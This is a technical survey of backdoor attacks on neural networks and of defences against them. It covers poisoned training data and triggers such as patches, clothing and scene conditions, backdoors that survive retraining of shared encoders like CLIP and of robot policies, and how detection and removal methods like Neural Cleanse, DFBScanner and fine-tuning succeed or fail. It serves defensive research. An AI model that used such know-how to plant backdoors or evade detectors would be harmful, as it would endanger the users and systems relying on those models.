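Wenger and colleagues' face experiment gives more direct evidence because they trained three architectures on the same kinds of poisoned photographs. The bandana had an ASR of 98% or 99% on all three. White tape had 98% on VGG16, 95% on ResNet50 and 81% on DenseNet. Earrings had 69% on VGG16, 58% on ResNet50 and 85% on DenseNet, but DenseNet's clean accuracy with the earrings fell to 63%, so its higher ASR came from a model that the poisoning had clearly damaged. A trigger that works well on one network is thus fairly likely to work well on another, but a weak trigger's ASR can vary widely between networks.

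### Retraining a backdoored model

Developers often keep the early layers of a model that somebody else trained and retrain the rest for a new task. A backdoor can survive this if the kept layers still compute a feature for the trigger and the retrained layers connect that feature to an output.

In the earlier example, the trigger feature is 0 on clean images and 1 on triggered ones, and its weight for "truck" is 12. Each training step changes a last-layer weight in proportion to the feature it multiplies, so retraining on clean images, where the feature is 0, leaves the weight at 12. If the developer replaces the last layer, that weight disappears, and the new layer's weights on the trigger feature keep their random starting values. The trigger can still disturb the answer, but it no longer leads to the attacker's class. In real networks, the feature is rarely exactly 0 on clean images,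 and many training programs shrink all weights slightly at each step, so the backdoor can fade.

In the first retraining experiment, by Gu and colleagues in the BadNets paper, the backdoor survived retraining but was much weaker. They took a US traffic-sign network in which a yellow square was meant to cause any wrong label, kept its convolutional layers, and retrained its fully connected layers on clean images of Swedish signs. The new network correctly classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs and 61.6% of those with the square. The US network had correctly classified only 1.3% of signs with the square.

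Later attacks solved the missing target class by manipulating the model's intermediate features. In *Latent Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Yao, Li and colleagues trained a model to give triggered images the same intermediate features as images of a chosen class, then removed that class from the model's outputs, which left the backdoor incomplete in the released model. If a developer later adds the class and keeps the early layers, the new last layer learns to recognise the class by features that triggered images share, so it assigns those images to the class too.

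*BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) applied the idea to image encoders, models that turn a picture into a list of features without classifying it. It trains the encoder to give images with a small white square the same features as a reference photograph, such as one of a truck, while keeping the features of clean images close to those from the original encoder. A classifier built on the frozen encoder then tends to give triggered images the same label as the reference photograph, even if the developer's data and training are clean. The encoders studied included CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with text.

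Many newer systems share such encoders. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots and other systems that act in the physical world, describes CLIP and SigLIP, a similar encoder, as common foundations whose weaknesses spread to every system built on them. For backdoors, "every system" is too strong. A backdoor could reach many systems, but its effect on each depends on whether the developer freezes or retrains the encoder, and on whether the later layers use the features that the trigger changes.

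A backdoor triggered by a real object has also survived retraining in a detector. For *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World*, Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025) collected about 11,800 images and video frames of people with T-shirts or hats as triggers. A T-shirt folds and stretches as its wearer moves, so it has no fixed pixel pattern. When the trigger is near a person, the backdoor removes that person's bounding box. The paper reports an average ASR of 78% after transfer learning on the detector CenterNet.

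Backdoor triggers for robot policies can be conditions in the scene rather than pixel patterns. *FlowHijack* (An, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses triggers such as an upside-down cup or an open drawer to attack models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot-arm movements. A cup would have much the same colours either way up, so the model has to recognise its position. The attacker fine-tunes a public model with a backdoor and releases it as an improved version, which developers may then adapt for many robots. An, Luo and colleagues report that the backdoor survives further fine-tuning on clean data.

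### From a driving world model to a planned path

BadDreamer's main result concerns an action module that the attacker did not tamper with. This separate module plans the car's path using the internal features of a video world model whose backdoor removes the yellow delivery rider from its predictions. Shuai and colleagues froze the world model and trained the action module on clean driving data.

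An action counted as unsafe if the plan kept the car going when it should have slowed down, yielded or stopped. In the main test, the rider was visible in all four frames the model saw. The broader test also included clips with the rider missing from some of those frames.

| World model and test | Rider vanishes from prediction | Unsafe action | Both in the same clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poison, main test | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
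| 2.5% poison, main test | 86.2% | 83.8% | 70.0% |
| 5% poison, main test | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |
| No poison, broader test | 11.3% | 8.7% | 5.7% |
| 5% poison, broader test | 78.4% | 75.3% | 64.8% |

The poison greatly increased unsafe actions, even though the action module's own training data was clean. The two controls, a rider in blue and a yellow bicycle, led to unsafe actions in 29.7% and 36.8% of clips.

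Shuai and colleagues attribute the unsafe actions to the rider vanishing from the predicted future, which leads the action module to plan for a clear road. The figures for 5% poison are compatible with this, since 93% of the clips in which the rider vanished also had an unsafe action. The figures for 2.5% poison are not compatible with it, because the action was unsafe in every clip in which the rider stayed visible but in only 81% of those in which the rider vanished. At that poison rate, 83.8% of clips had an unsafe action and 70.0% had both an unsafe action and a vanished rider. The difference, 13.8%, equals the share of clips in which the rider stayed visible.

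One possible reason is that the action module uses the internal features, which the backdoor may corrupt even when the predicted picture still shows a rider. The small number of clips may also contribute. Eight of the nine rates in the main test match whole numbers of clips out of 80. If the test used 80 clips, the rider remained in only 11.

On clean data, the poisoned world models also predicted higher-quality video and planned more accurate paths than the unpoisoned one. The poisoning is unlikely to have caused this, so the training runs may have differed in some other way, or the scores may vary a lot from run to run.

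The study did not use the planned paths to steer a car, even in simulation, so it does not measure collisions. Freezing the world model kept the backdoor intact, because training the action module could not change the poisoned weights. Retraining both parts together on clean driving data might give a different result.

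## Detecting and removing pixel-pattern backdoors

A defender who knows the trigger can test for it. When the trigger is unknown, many defences rely on an assumption about it, such as that it covers a small region or has a single colour, and they tend to fail when the assumption is wrong. Others look for traces of the backdoor in the model's weights or in its behaviour on clean images. A defender can also try to erase the backdoor by retraining the model, without finding the trigger.

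### Searching for a small patch

In trigger inversion, a defender searches for a small pattern that makes the model give many inputs the same output. In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues applied it to image classifiers. The defender needs the model and some correctly labelled images, but not the original training data.

In an ordinary model, it takes a large change to turn every picture into a "truck". In a backdoored model, the trigger already does this, so the smallest change that works on every picture can be no larger than the trigger. Neural Cleanse treats each class $y$ in turn as the possible target and uses the stamping formula to search for a mask $\alpha$ and a trigger picture $t$:

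$$\min_{\alpha,\,t}\ \sum_x L\big(f_\theta((1-\alpha)\otimes x+\alpha\otimes t),\,y\big)+\lambda\,\|\alpha\|_1$$

The first term is small when the stamped images get the label $y$. The second sums the mask's entries, one per pixel, to penalise large masks. The program adjusts $\lambda$ during the search so that the pattern still works on nearly all images.

This gives one mask size $s_i$ per class. To find a class whose mask is unusually small, Neural Cleanse calculates an anomaly index:

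$$\frac{|s_i-\text{median}(s)|}{1.4826\cdot\text{MAD}}$$

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the mask sizes from their median. The factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a bell curve. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

Here is an example with invented mask sizes for ten classes: 8 for "truck" and 74, 76, 79, 82, 85, 88, 91, 95 and 97 for the others. The median is 83.5 and the MAD is 7.5. The index for "truck" is 75.5 / 11.12, or about 6.8, and no other class exceeds 1.3. Neural Cleanse would report a backdoor with "truck" as its target.

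The test assumes that most classes have no backdoor. If six of the ten were targets, the median would be small and none of them would stand out.

### Large, scattered and many-coloured triggers

A solid 3-by-3 patch has a mask size of 9, far smaller than the masks for ordinary classes in this example. A picture blended over a whole CIFAR-10 image at $\alpha = 0.1$ has a mask size of $1{,}024 \cdot 0.1 \approx 102$, which is larger than all of them. The search might find a smaller pattern that activates the same backdoor, but this isn't guaranteed. If it found one of size 70 for "truck", the index would be only 1.2 and the model would pass.

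Scattered pixels are harder to search for than a solid patch, although the mask is no larger, since nine separate pixels have the same total as a 3-by-3 square. If the backdoor responds only when many pixels are in place, each one contributes little by itself, and the penalty can remove that pixel from the mask before the search finds a working pattern. Separate colours make the search harder still, because a patch of one colour has three colour values to find, while a pattern of 900 separately coloured pixels has 2,700.

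However, a large colour set can also help the defender. If any scatter of brown pixels activates the backdoor, the defender needs to find only one of many working patterns. A large, fixed pattern is harder to find because many pixels must have the right colours together.

Wang, Mei and colleagues point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022) that earlier inversion methods assume a static pattern and miss triggers without one, such as a change of image style. Their method, FeatureRE, looks for the trigger in the model's internal features instead.

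Yu and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE on backdoored classifiers with several types of trigger. On MNIST, where every trigger was a BadNets patch, Neural Cleanse found all 20 backdoors with no false alarms. On the other three datasets, which also had blended, warped and colour-reduced triggers, it found between 53% and 70% of the backdoors and wrongly flagged 13% to 18% of the clean models. The paper gives Neural Cleanse an overall detection rate of 45.33%, but its results for the four datasets work out at 58.3%. FeatureRE found 43.67% overall, so searching for triggers in the model's features did not solve the problem here.

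Inversion is also slow because it needs a separate search for every class. Yu and colleagues report a time of over eight days for Neural Cleanse on a model with 250 classes.

### Scanning the last layer

Yu and colleagues' method, DFBScanner, uses only the weights and biases of a classifier's last layer. It doesn't search for a trigger and makes no direct assumption about the trigger's region or colours.

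In the earlier last-layer example, training gave the trigger feature a weight of 12 for "truck". Suppose the other weights for each class have a length (the square root of the sum of their squares) of 5. The trigger's weight then raises the length for "truck" to $\sqrt{5^2+12^2} = 13$, which makes that class an obvious outlier.

Backdoors leave different traces in different networks, so DFBScanner has 62 measures to choose from, including the average weight, the length and the bias. It averages the chosen measures into a score for each class, then compares the list of scores with the average list from clean models. If the two lists are too dissimilar, it flags the model and identifies the highest-scoring class as the target.

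| Dataset | Neural Cleanse: backdoors found | Neural Cleanse: false alarms | DFBScanner: backdoors found | DFBScanner: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.78% | 18.18% | 88.33% | 1.52% |
| Traffic signs | 54.16% | 12.82% | 99.03% | 0% |
| TinyImageNet | 69.64% | 15.91% | 97.86% | 2.27% |

Across all 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean models in this comparison, DFBScanner found 97.17% of the backdoors, with a false alarm rate of 0.95%. It took about one millisecond per model on an ordinary processor. On the full collection of 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean models, it found 97.22% of the backdoors, but the false alarm rate rose to 4.19%.

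Yu and colleagues also tested DFBScanner on 360 BadNets backdoors whose patches varied in size, position and colour, and it found 332. Of the 28 it missed, 24 were in one small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, so detection depended more on the network's architecture than on the patch.

The scan's main drawback is the preparation it requires. To choose the measures and thresholds, Yu and colleagues first trained 160 clean and 864 backdoored models on the same datasets and architectures as in the test. They also tried the scan without this reference set, by mixing a few backdoored models into a large collection of clean ones and looking for outliers. With three backdoored models for each combination of dataset and architecture, the scan found 51 of 54 and raised no false alarms. A defender who has only a single unfamiliar model lacks such a collection for comparison.

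The standard poisoning rate in the benchmark was 10%, so the results don't show how well DFBScanner detects backdoors planted at much lower rates. It also works only on classifiers and doesn't remove the backdoors it finds.

### From one label to many boxes

Neural Cleanse needs a clear goal for its search, such as making the model label every image "truck". Attacks on object detectors have no single goal of this kind. A detector with 80 classes has 80 possible target classes but 80 × 79 = 6,320 pairs of a true class and a false one. For attacks that add objects, a small mask may not indicate a backdoor, because a search for a pattern that makes a clean detector report a person could produce a small picture of a person.

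*ODSCAN* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2024) adapted trigger inversion to object detectors. To make the search manageable, it assumes that the trigger acts locally and changes one particular class into another. It searches for a patch of a single colour inside a polygon, adjusting the colour as it goes.

In *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ODSCAN on attacks that affect the whole scene. It flagged none of 216 backdoored detectors, even when they raised the number of search steps from 30 to 100. They attribute this to ODSCAN's assumptions, since these attacks have no single pair of classes and a trigger such as a chessboard has no single colour. The test was far outside what ODSCAN was designed for, so it doesn't show how well ODSCAN finds a plain patch that turns one class into another.

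Their own method, DistScan, uses the candidate boxes that a detector proposes before non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes duplicates. On clean images, the classes of these boxes should occur about as often as they did in the training data. Backdoor training changes these frequencies even when no trigger is present. For example, attacks with a target class make that class more common among the candidates.

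DistScan measures the shift with the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the class shares $P$ in the candidate boxes and $Q$ in the training data:

$$\text{JS}(P\,\|\,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_c P_c\ln\frac{P_c}{M_c}+\tfrac12\sum_c Q_c\ln\frac{Q_c}{M_c},\qquad M_c=\frac{P_c+Q_c}{2}$$

DistScan flags a detector when the divergence between the class distribution of its candidate boxes and that of the training objects exceeds a threshold. Suppose people, cars and dogs make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the training objects. If the candidate boxes are 52%, 29% and 19%, the divergence is about 0.0002. If they are 70%, 20% and 10%, it is about 0.022, about a hundred times larger.

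The main test used 288 detectors, 72 of them clean, covering YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN on the VOC and COCO photographs. DistScan averaged 96.99% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. This is a best case, because Wang, Zhao and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on the tested models and kept only very strong backdoors, which cut mAP on triggered images to below 5%.

They then tested 360 more detectors, including some with BadDet's attacks on single objects. They scored the methods by AUROC, the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. DistScan averaged 0.87 and ODSCAN 0.58.

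DistScan makes no assumption about the trigger's appearance, but its accuracy depends heavily on its settings. It ignores candidate boxes below a minimum confidence. On Faster R-CNN with COCO, raising this minimum from 0.0005 to 0.001 cut accuracy from 95.37% to 67.59%. Using whole photographs instead of cropped objects had a similar effect. The defender must also know how often each class occurred in the training data, and may have to rely on the supplier for this information.

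*Towards Robust Object Detection* (2024) instead looks for disagreement between the two stages of a detector such as Faster R-CNN. Dunnett and colleagues call it the only removal method designed specifically for detectors, but it doesn't work on one-stage detectors such as YOLO. At detecting backdoors, it averaged 0.73 in the same test of 360 models. In the main test, it found 15 of 18 backdoors meant to misclassify every object in COCO images, but also flagged 12 of 18 clean detectors.

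### Checking training data and incoming images

A defender who has the training set can search it for poisoned images, unless the attacker tampered with the training code or the weights instead. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced activation clustering, which trains a model on the suspect data and compares its internal features for all images with the same label. A class labelled "truck" might contain 5,000 real trucks and 500 other objects with a trigger. The network recognises the two groups for different reasons, so their features should form separate clusters.

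Clustering image features works for any trigger region or colour set, as long as clean and triggered images form separate clusters. In Yu and colleagues' plots, their features overlapped in some networks. The method also assumes one label per image, while a segmentation image has a label for every pixel and may contain a dozen classes.

Other defences act on each image as it arrives. Mirroring the image disabled one static trigger in CIFAR-10 classifiers, but it relies on the trigger being in a fixed position. For object detectors, Zhang, Wang and colleagues developed TRACE in *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025). It alters an image's background and foreground and measures how much the confidence in each object varies. Confidence in a triggered object tends to stay unusually steady when the background changes. They report a 30% improvement in AUROC over earlier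 defences.

In the BadSeg paper, Zhang and colleagues adapted three image checks from classification to segmentation. STRIP alters the image and looks for unusually stable predictions, TeCo measures how different kinds of image damage affect the output, and Beatrix looks for unusual statistics in the internal features. Across nine kinds of attack, STRIP scored between 0.43 and 0.52 on the same 0-to-1 scale, too low to be useful. The highest scores were 0.61 for TeCo and 0.66 for Beatrix.

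The AUROC scores for TeCo and Beatrix may be too low. AUROC should cover all thresholds, but TeCo's score changes with the threshold, and Beatrix's always equals its accuracy. Both scores therefore seem to come from yes-or-no decisions at a fixed threshold, and a better threshold might separate the images more clearly. Still, a segmentation backdoor often changes only part of the output, which leaves little evidence for a whole-image check to detect.

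An attacker who knows a defence can often design a backdoor that evades it, so a detection rate measured on existing attacks may not hold for new ones.

### Guarantees for small patches

Voting can guarantee that a classifier's answer withstands every trigger patch up to a given width, including patches nobody has tried. Suppose a classifier divides a 32-pixel-wide image into eight vertical strips, each 4 pixels wide, labels each strip without seeing the others, and outputs the most common label. A trigger 3 pixels wide can touch at most two strips. If the clean image gets seven votes for "cat" and one for "truck", the trigger can at worst reduce the vote to five against three, which still gives "cat".

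The patch's colours and position make no difference. The argument holds even if the network has a backdoor, because the trigger can't affect strips it doesn't touch. But if the clean vote is five to three, two changed votes are enough to reverse it. Narrow strips also contain little of the object, so clean accuracy is likely to fall.

The guarantee depends on the width of the region the trigger spans, not on its number of pixels. It fails when the trigger touches every strip, which can happen with nine pixels scattered across the whole image or with a picture blended into it. The guarantee also doesn't carry over directly to lane detection or segmentation, where the model needs a wide view of the scene.

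Voting among classifiers can also limit the effect of poisoned training data, whatever the trigger looks like. A developer could divide 50,000 images into 250 parts by their order in the dataset and train a separate classifier on each. An attacker who alters 20 images can influence at most 20 classifiers and so cannot overturn a lead of more than 40 votes. At a poisoning rate of 1%, however, the attacker alters 500 images, enough to reach every classifier. Each classifier also has only 200 images to learn from.

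### Removing a backdoor by pruning and retraining

In the earlier example of a trigger feature that is 0 on every clean image, retraining on clean images left the backdoor intact. Deleting the neuron that computes the feature would remove the backdoor without reducing clean accuracy. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) tested pruning, which deletes neurons that are rarely active on clean images, and fine-tuning, which continues training on clean data. They concluded that neither is enough alone and combined the two. Wang, Yao and colleagues later found that this combination quickly reduced the accuracy of their traffic-sign classifier.

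In the BadLANE paper, Zhang and colleagues tested pruning and fine-tuning separately on a LaneATT lane detector whose backdoor shifted lanes by 60 pixels. Fine-tuning on clean data lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 3.45% after 25 epochs (passes through the data) and by 7.41% after 50. The 50-epoch reduction was less than a fifth of what full removal would have achieved, since the ASR started at 94% and a detector that ignores the trigger scores about 53%.

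Pruning damaged the detector before it removed the backdoor. Deleting 75 of the 512 neurons in one layer reduced clean accuracy from 95.48% to 90.36%, but reduced the attack success rate (ASR) only from 94.45% to 92.30%. With 125 deleted, clean accuracy was 30.10% and the ASR was still 62.44%. The backdoor evidently did not depend only on neurons with low activation on clean images. These tests covered one detector and one attack goal.

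Dunnett and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored traffic-sign detectors on 50 or 100 clean images, about 2% or 4% of the training set. They tested ordinary fine-tuning and a version that favours weights where small changes have little effect on the loss, repeating each test with ten random sets of images. The attack success rate of BadDet+'s disappearance attack was between 84% and 98% before fine-tuning and stayed above 40% in most cases afterwards, so fine-tuning may have weakened the backdoor considerably without making the detector safe. For misclassification attacks, the older BadDet generally survived better than BadDet+, except on FCOS.

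In the BadSeg experiments, fine-tuning worked better with more clean data. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned each segmentation network for ten epochs on 1%, 5% or 10% of the clean data. They also tried pruning and ABL, which uses loss to separate out suspicious training images and retrains on the rest. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent.

| Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning, 1% | Fine-tuning, 5% | Fine-tuning, 10% | Pruning, 10% of channels | ABL |
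|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car as person | 93.52 | 92.92 | 60.70 | 48.97 | 93.40 | 78.04 |
| Car as road | 94.28 | 90.54 | 61.97 | 52.93 | 93.41 | 77.50 |
| Road as car | 98.35 | 97.56 | 72.34 | 58.12 | 97.98 | 89.62 |
| Pavement as road | 93.15 | 91.87 | 68.45 | 56.34 | 94.65 | 90.85 |
| Influencer attack | 83.14 | 80.21 | 52.56 | 38.67 | 82.01 | 71.77 |

Fine-tuning on 10% of the data roughly halved the success of most attacks, while pruning had almost no effect. ABL had a modest effect and lowered clean mIoU on the four BadSeg attacks from about 63% to between 52% and 59%. It could not reliably separate clean images from poisoned ones because their losses overlapped too much.

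Zhang and colleagues conclude that the six defences do not reliably stop the attacks, which is right for the versions they tested. But they designed the attack and also adapted the defences, most of which came from image classification. A method built for segmentation might do better. The trend in the table also does not show whether even more clean data or longer fine-tuning would remove the backdoor.

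### Judging whether a backdoor is gone

All these removal tests use the trigger from training, or one much like it. Abad and colleagues, who argue that other patterns can activate the same backdoor, tested repaired classifiers with both the original trigger and newly optimised ones. The repair method BAN fine-tunes the network while disturbing its neurons. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the original trigger's ASR to between 8% and 21%, close to chance, but the alternative triggers still succeeded on 74% to 87% of images. After NAD, which trains the network to imitate a clean one's internal responses, the ASR was 7% to 10% for the original trigger and 63% to 85% for the alternatives.

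They also gave the defender the exact trigger. Fine-tuning on triggered images with correct labels brought the original trigger's ASR close to chance for most kinds of trigger, but alternative patterns often still worked. Neural Cleanse can repair a model in the same way, using the pattern it finds. One pattern that exposes the backdoor is enough for detection, but training the model to ignore that pattern may leave others that work.

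However, the alternative triggers may not use the backdoor. If a repaired network were no easier to push towards the attacker's class than a clean one, the remaining success would be ordinary weakness to adversarial changes, but Abad and colleagues did not run the searches on clean networks to check. Before repair, the same kind of search had succeeded on 92% to 100% of CIFAR-10 images, so the repairs made it at least somewhat harder.

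A simpler test, which needs no optimisation, is to vary the original trigger and check whether the repaired model responds. Some triggers work better when they are stronger than in training, so a model that ignores the original may still respond to a brighter, larger or more solid version. It may also respond to the same pattern in another place.
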